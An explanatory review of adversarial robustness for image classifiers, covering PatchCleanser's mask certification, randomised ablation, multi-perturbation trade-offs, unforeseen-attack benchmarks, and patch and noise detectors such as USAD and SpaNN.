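Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, hide the patch behind a mask. They assume one square patch of a known maximum size and choose masks so that at least one covers the patch wherever it lies. For an image n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k masks along each side, the spacing s and mask width m are

s = (n − p + 1)/k, rounded up, and m = p + s − 1

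For a 224 by 224 image, a patch 32 pixels wide (2 per cent of the area) and k = 6, this gives 36 masks, each 64 pixels wide. The defence then works in two rounds:

1. Apply each mask in turn and classify the result. If all 36 labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose label differs from the most common one. Leave it in place, add each of the 36 masks as a second mask, and classify again.
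3. If all the labels for one of these first masks agree, return that label.
4. If none of them passes, return the most common label from the first round.

An image is certified if the classifier labels the clean version correctly under all 666 pairs of masks, including each mask paired with itself. The proof follows from the covering condition. At least one mask hides the patch and yields the correct label, so the first-round labels can't all agree on a wrong one. If a first mask misses the patch and produces a wrong label, one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct label, so the second-round labels disagree. If the correct label is in the minority, the mask that hides the patch passes step 3, because with the patch hidden the classifier gives the correct label under every second mask.

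The proof assumes nothing about the patch's contents, so it also holds against an attacker who knows the defence. Xiang and colleagues report these results for a vision transformer on ImageNet:

| Patch area | Accuracy on clean images | Certified accuracy | Best earlier certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84.1% | 66.4% | 32.3% |
| 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% | 26.0% |
| 3% | 83.8% | 59.0% | 19.7% |

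The same network without the defence scores 84.8 per cent on clean images, so the defence lowers accuracy by about one point. Its main drawback is computing time, since each image needs at least 36 runs of the classifier. For a patch 112 pixels wide, which covers a quarter of the picture, certified accuracy is still 20.5 per cent.

Masking does not help against noise over the whole image. Every mask leaves most of the noise uncovered, so the classifier may give the same wrong label 36 times, in which case the defence returns that label in step 1.

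### Why masks don't work for scattered pixels

If an attacker can place K patches, the defender must try every combination of K masks, and can certify an image only if the model labels it correctly under every combination of 2K masks. Xiang and colleagues tested this for K = 2 on 500 ImageNet images. They certified 45.8 per cent of images against two patches that each covered 1 per cent of the image, compared with 63.2 per cent against one patch that covered 2 per cent.

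Now suppose the attacker changes 20 scattered pixels, which amount to 20 one-pixel patches. With k = 6, the formula gives 36 masks that cover the picture with almost no overlap. The 20 pixels may lie under 20 different masks, so the defender has to try 7.3 billion combinations of 20 masks. Even with a fast enough computer, the defence could not certify any image, because two of these combinations can together hide the whole picture, and no classifier can label a blank image.

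Smaller masks would leave more of the picture visible, but there would be far more ways to combine them. The defender needs at least 400 masks to keep two combinations of 20 from hiding more than a tenth of the picture, and there are about 3 × 10³³ ways to choose 20 masks from 400. For 2,500 scattered pixels, there are more than 10^4,300 possible sets of positions.

Randomised ablation, which Levine and Feizi proposed for sparse attacks, replaces the enumeration with sampling. It keeps r of the image's n pixels at random, deletes the rest, classifies what remains, and takes a vote over many such samples. A sample that misses all k altered pixels gives the same label as before. The attacker can therefore affect at most a share

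Δ = 1 − C(n − k, r) / C(n, r)

of the samples, where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r pixels from n. If the correct label wins with a share above 1/2 + Δ, no change to k pixels can overturn it, however strong the change.

If each sample keeps 1,000 pixels of the 224 by 224 image, 20 altered pixels give Δ = 0.33, so the correct label needs more than 83 per cent of the votes. The certificate can cover at most 34 altered pixels, where Δ is close to one half. To certify 2,500 altered pixels, the classifier would have to recognise the photograph from samples of at most 13 pixels each.

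The same voting idea can tolerate many more altered pixels when they form a patch. In De-randomized Smoothing, one of the earlier patch defences in the PatchCleanser comparison, the classifier sees one block or strip of the image at a time. If the strip is 25 columns wide and can wrap around the edge, a patch 32 pixels wide overlaps the strip in 56 of the strip's 224 possible positions, and so can affect a quarter of the votes. The same 1,024 pixels scattered over the image could touch every strip. The defence certified only 14.0 per cent of ImageNet images against patches of this size, because a strip is hard to classify.

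The next table shows which of the three example perturbations each certificate could cover. The assumed settings are σ = 0.5 for smoothing, masks for patches up to 50 pixels wide, and 1,000 kept pixels for ablation.

| Perturbation | Randomised smoothing | PatchCleanser | Randomised ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: faint noise everywhere | No | No | No |
| B: 50 by 50 patch | No | Yes | No |
| C: one pixel | Yes | Yes | Yes |

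A "no" means that the proof doesn't cover the attack, which may still fail. The entries depend on the L2 length of the change for smoothing, its position and extent for PatchCleanser, and the number of pixels changed for ablation. None of the proofs depends on whether a person would notice the change.

### Two attacks that no classifier can resist together

Adversarial training has no such proof, so researchers mostly have to test how far it carries over from one attack to another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, also found a simple problem where it can't carry over at all.

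Each input belongs to class +1 or −1. It has one strong feature, which usually equals the class, and many weak features, which are mostly random noise but have an average very slightly in the direction of the class. If there are 10,000 weak features, each with an average of 0.02 in that direction and a standard deviation of 1, their sum averages 200 with a standard deviation of 100. The sign of the sum therefore gives the right class 97.7 per cent of the time.

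An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.04 can shift the average of every weak feature from 0.02 to −0.02. The sign of their sum is then correct only 2.3 per cent of the time, while the strong feature hardly changes. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can change the strong feature from 1 to −1, but can shift the sum of the weak features by only 2. A classifier that relies on the strong feature therefore resists L-infinity attacks but fails against L1 attacks, and one that relies on the weak features does the opposite.

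Combining the features doesn't help. Take an input whose strong feature points to +1 while its weak features lean towards −1. Its true label may be +1, if the L-infinity attack changed the weak features, or −1, if the L1 attack changed the strong one, and the two cases look the same. Whatever the classifier outputs, its average error over the two attacks is at least one half, no better than always guessing the same class. Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for L-infinity noise and small rotations or shifts, in which the geometric attack hides the strong feature by moving it among the weak ones.

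They chose this problem because it is simple, and they don't claim that photographs work the same way. The conflict was milder in their experiments. They attacked each training image in several ways and trained either on the most damaging result or on all of them. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained on the most damaging result usually made 5 to 10 per cent more errors than networks trained against a single attack.

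The exception was MNIST with L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks together, where accuracy fell to 52 per cent under attacks that don't use gradients. Training had made the network's gradients misleading, so it looked robust to L1 and L2 changes under gradient attacks when it wasn't. A follow-up, *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), compared its method with these results and again stressed the need to test with repeated restarts and a broad set of attacks.

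### Attacks the defender did not train for

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues used ImageNet-100 to test 48 adversarially trained networks against eight attacks. Two were ordinary L-infinity and L2 noise. The other six were meant only for testing: L1 noise, smooth warping of the image, changes to the frequencies that JPEG files store, and computer-generated fog, snow and striped texture, all adjusted to fool the network.

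Raw accuracies would be hard to compare, because fog at one setting may simply be a stronger attack than snow at another. The group therefore scored each network as

100 × (its accuracy, summed over six attack strengths) / (the best accuracy from training on that attack, summed over the same strengths)

A score of 100 means the network does as well as a specialist. The last column is the average score across the six test attacks.

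| Training | Clean accuracy | L-infinity score | L2 score | Six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

In tests by Kang and colleagues, training on L2 noise raised the average score against the six other attacks from 14.0 to 50.7, about half of what a defence specialised for each attack achieves. The average slightly overstates how well the defence transfers because it includes L1 noise. Even so, their conclusion that existing defences give little robustness to unforeseen attacks seems too harsh.

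In the third row, the score against L2 noise fell from 73.6 to 41.9 when the group increased the L-infinity budget from 4/255 to 32/255. The most common defence against whole-image noise became much worse against another type of that noise. This is the larger surprise, because a reader who knew only that both attacks usually change the whole image would have expected the score to rise.

### Training on several attacks at once

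More recent work still treats transfer between classes as an open problem. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) measures how three further rounds of training on one of 21 attacks change a network's accuracy against the others. Training on Lp noise helped against most semantic attacks, but training on most semantic attacks lowered robustness to Lp noise.

The paper attributes such losses to incompatible constraint sets, but its measurements can't establish that, because a network trained on one attack after another may instead be forgetting what it learned earlier. The one-way pattern also fits poorly with a sharp boundary between noise and semantic changes, which should block transfer in both directions.

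Methods are hard to compare because papers use "union" for different quantities. *S2O* (2026) counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all three of the L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks, whereas *Generalist++* (2025) averages the accuracies under L2 and L-infinity. If a network scores 60 per cent under one attack and 40 per cent under the other, the average is 50 per cent, but the share of images classified correctly under both could be anywhere from 0 to 40 per cent.

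*S2O* adds a penalty to an existing training method and claims the best union accuracy on CIFAR-10 at two sets of budgets. The first set allows changes of 2/255 under L-infinity, 0.5 under L2 and 12 under L1. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 gives an L2 length of 0.43, so every image within the L-infinity budget is also within the L2 budget. The test therefore covers only two distinct constraints, L2 and L1. In the second set, with budgets of 8/255, 1.5 and 12, none of the budgets contains another.

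In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026), robust accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 also fell when the attacker could use several norms. All three of these papers combine norms with other norms. There is less evidence on noise and patches, the pair at the centre of the usual classification. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) claims that no research addresses both together, but its own benchmark uses natural noise, such as random grain, and adversarial noise is planned for later work.

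Experiments with other aims give some indirect evidence that protection can carry over from one class to another, by amounts that could not be predicted from the class names. Pintor and colleagues' patches reduced the accuracy of noise-trained networks less than that of three ordinary ones. Zhong and Liu's training on scattered pixels helped a good deal against two small patches on CIFAR-10 but only slightly on ImageNet-100.

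### A noise detector that also finds sparse attacks

A defender can also try to notice an attack without correcting the label. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, test a batch of incoming images together:

1. Keep a reference set of clean images, and extract the classifier's internal features for both the reference set and the batch.
2. Compare how widely the features spread in each set.
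3. Add Gaussian noise to every image, and compare how much the features move.
4. Combine the two differences into one number.
5. Shuffle the images between the two sets many times, and raise an alarm if the real number exceeds 95 per cent of the shuffled ones.

The shuffling limits false alarms to about 5 per cent when the batch comes from the same source as the reference set. Zhou and colleagues focused on dense L-infinity and L2 noise, but they also tested attacks that changed 10 to 100 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image and attacks with L1 budgets of 10 to 30. The detector caught every attacked batch at nearly all settings and did only slightly worse at the smallest L1 budget.

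This is evidence against a sharp boundary between dense and sparse attacks, at least inside the network. Twenty bright dots look very different from faint noise across the whole image, but both seem to leave the network's features in an unusual state.

But the sparse attackers didn't know about the detector. Zhou and colleagues tested attackers who did, under L-infinity and L2 budgets, and detection was less reliable. With L-infinity noise of 4/255 and batches of ten images, detection fell from 100 to 81.8 per cent. Detection using only the measure of spread, which had worked best against L1 attacks, fell from 100 to 18.6 per cent. Under a stronger L2 attack, the full detector caught only 44.8 per cent of batches of 50. A sparse attacker who set out to evade the detector might be as successful.

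The main tests also used batches in which every image was adversarial. When an L-infinity attacker altered one image in a batch of 50, the alarm rate was 5 per cent, the same as for clean images. The method also detects any change in the kind of image it receives. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of ordinary photographs in the same ten categories, its two measures raised false alarms on 7.8 and 9.8 per cent of batches. Such a detector will work across classes of adversarial change partly because it reacts to anything unusual.

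### Patch detectors that fail on patches

*SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) detects patches by looking for the dense clusters of strong activity they cause in a network's first layer. Earlier detectors use one fixed threshold to define strong activity. SpaNN uses 20, groups the active points into clusters at each threshold, and passes the number and tightness of the clusters to a small network that predicts whether the image contains a patch. The researchers trained it only on images with a single patch. The table shows how accurately it and three other detectors distinguish clean ImageNet images from successfully attacked ones.

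| Detector | One patch | Two patches | Four patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaNN | 96.7% | 96.6% | 97.3% |
| Themis | 97.7% | 63.9% | 57.8% |
| Jedi | 89.1% | 83.0% | 80.0% |
| NAPGuard | 69.8% | 75.8% | 88.7% |

Themis is the best of the four defences against one patch, but against four patches it does little better than guessing. It hides one suspicious region at a time and raises an alarm if the label changes. Adding a second patch was enough to defeat it, because hiding one patch leaves the other in place and the wrong label may stay.

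Each extra patch in this test also adds to the altered area, which may make the attack easier for SpaNN to spot. In a test on photographs of pedestrians, Byrd Victorica and colleagues split one patch into two while keeping the total area fixed, and SpaNN's accuracy still rose from 90.2 to 95.1 per cent. They also designed patches to evade SpaNN, but only single patches, and only against a model that locates people. As these patches became harder to detect, they became less effective at fooling the model. SpaNN has not been tested against attacks that use several patches and are designed by someone who knows about it.

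Other patch defences rely on properties that patches often have but don't need. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) explains that one of them, LGS, looks for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, so an attacker can get past it with a smoother patch, which still fits the mask formula. The same evaluation found that attackers who knew the defence easily bypassed SAC but not PAD, although both target patches.

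### Real differences or habits of testing

On one reading, the classes mark real differences in how models fail, and the certificates are the best evidence for this. A few dozen masks can cover every position of a patch because its pixels are connected, but no similarly small set can cover every arrangement of thousands of scattered pixels. Tramèr and Boneh's problem also shows that a classifier can need opposite properties to resist two kinds of attack, though the conflict may be weaker for photographs.

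The classes may instead mostly reflect how researchers build and test defences. Researchers often study patches as a separate subject. *From Vulnerability to Robustness* (2025), for example, surveys only patch attacks and defences, and begins by contrasting patches with faint noise. If each group trains and tests its defences on its own kind of attack, those defences will look specialised whether or not the underlying weaknesses differ.

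The experiments favour this second reading more than the proofs do. They suggest that class is a poor guide to whether a defence will carry over. Strong L-infinity training undermined robustness to L2 noise, although both are whole-image changes, and Themis failed when the attacker used two patches instead of one. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy fell from 68.2 to 49.8 per cent when the attacker could use any rectangle covering 1 per cent of the image instead of a square. Some defences also helped outside their own class. L2 training improved robustness to fog and snow, and a detector designed for dense noise detected sparse attacks.

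The two readings concern different things, and both can be partly right. Certified defences rely on proofs that depend on the exact constraint set, so it matters a lot whether the changed pixels form one connected region or are scattered. For trained defences and detectors, the labels "noise" and "patch" are poor substitutes for specifying the norm, the budget, the number of patches, and whether the attacker knew what the defence checks for.
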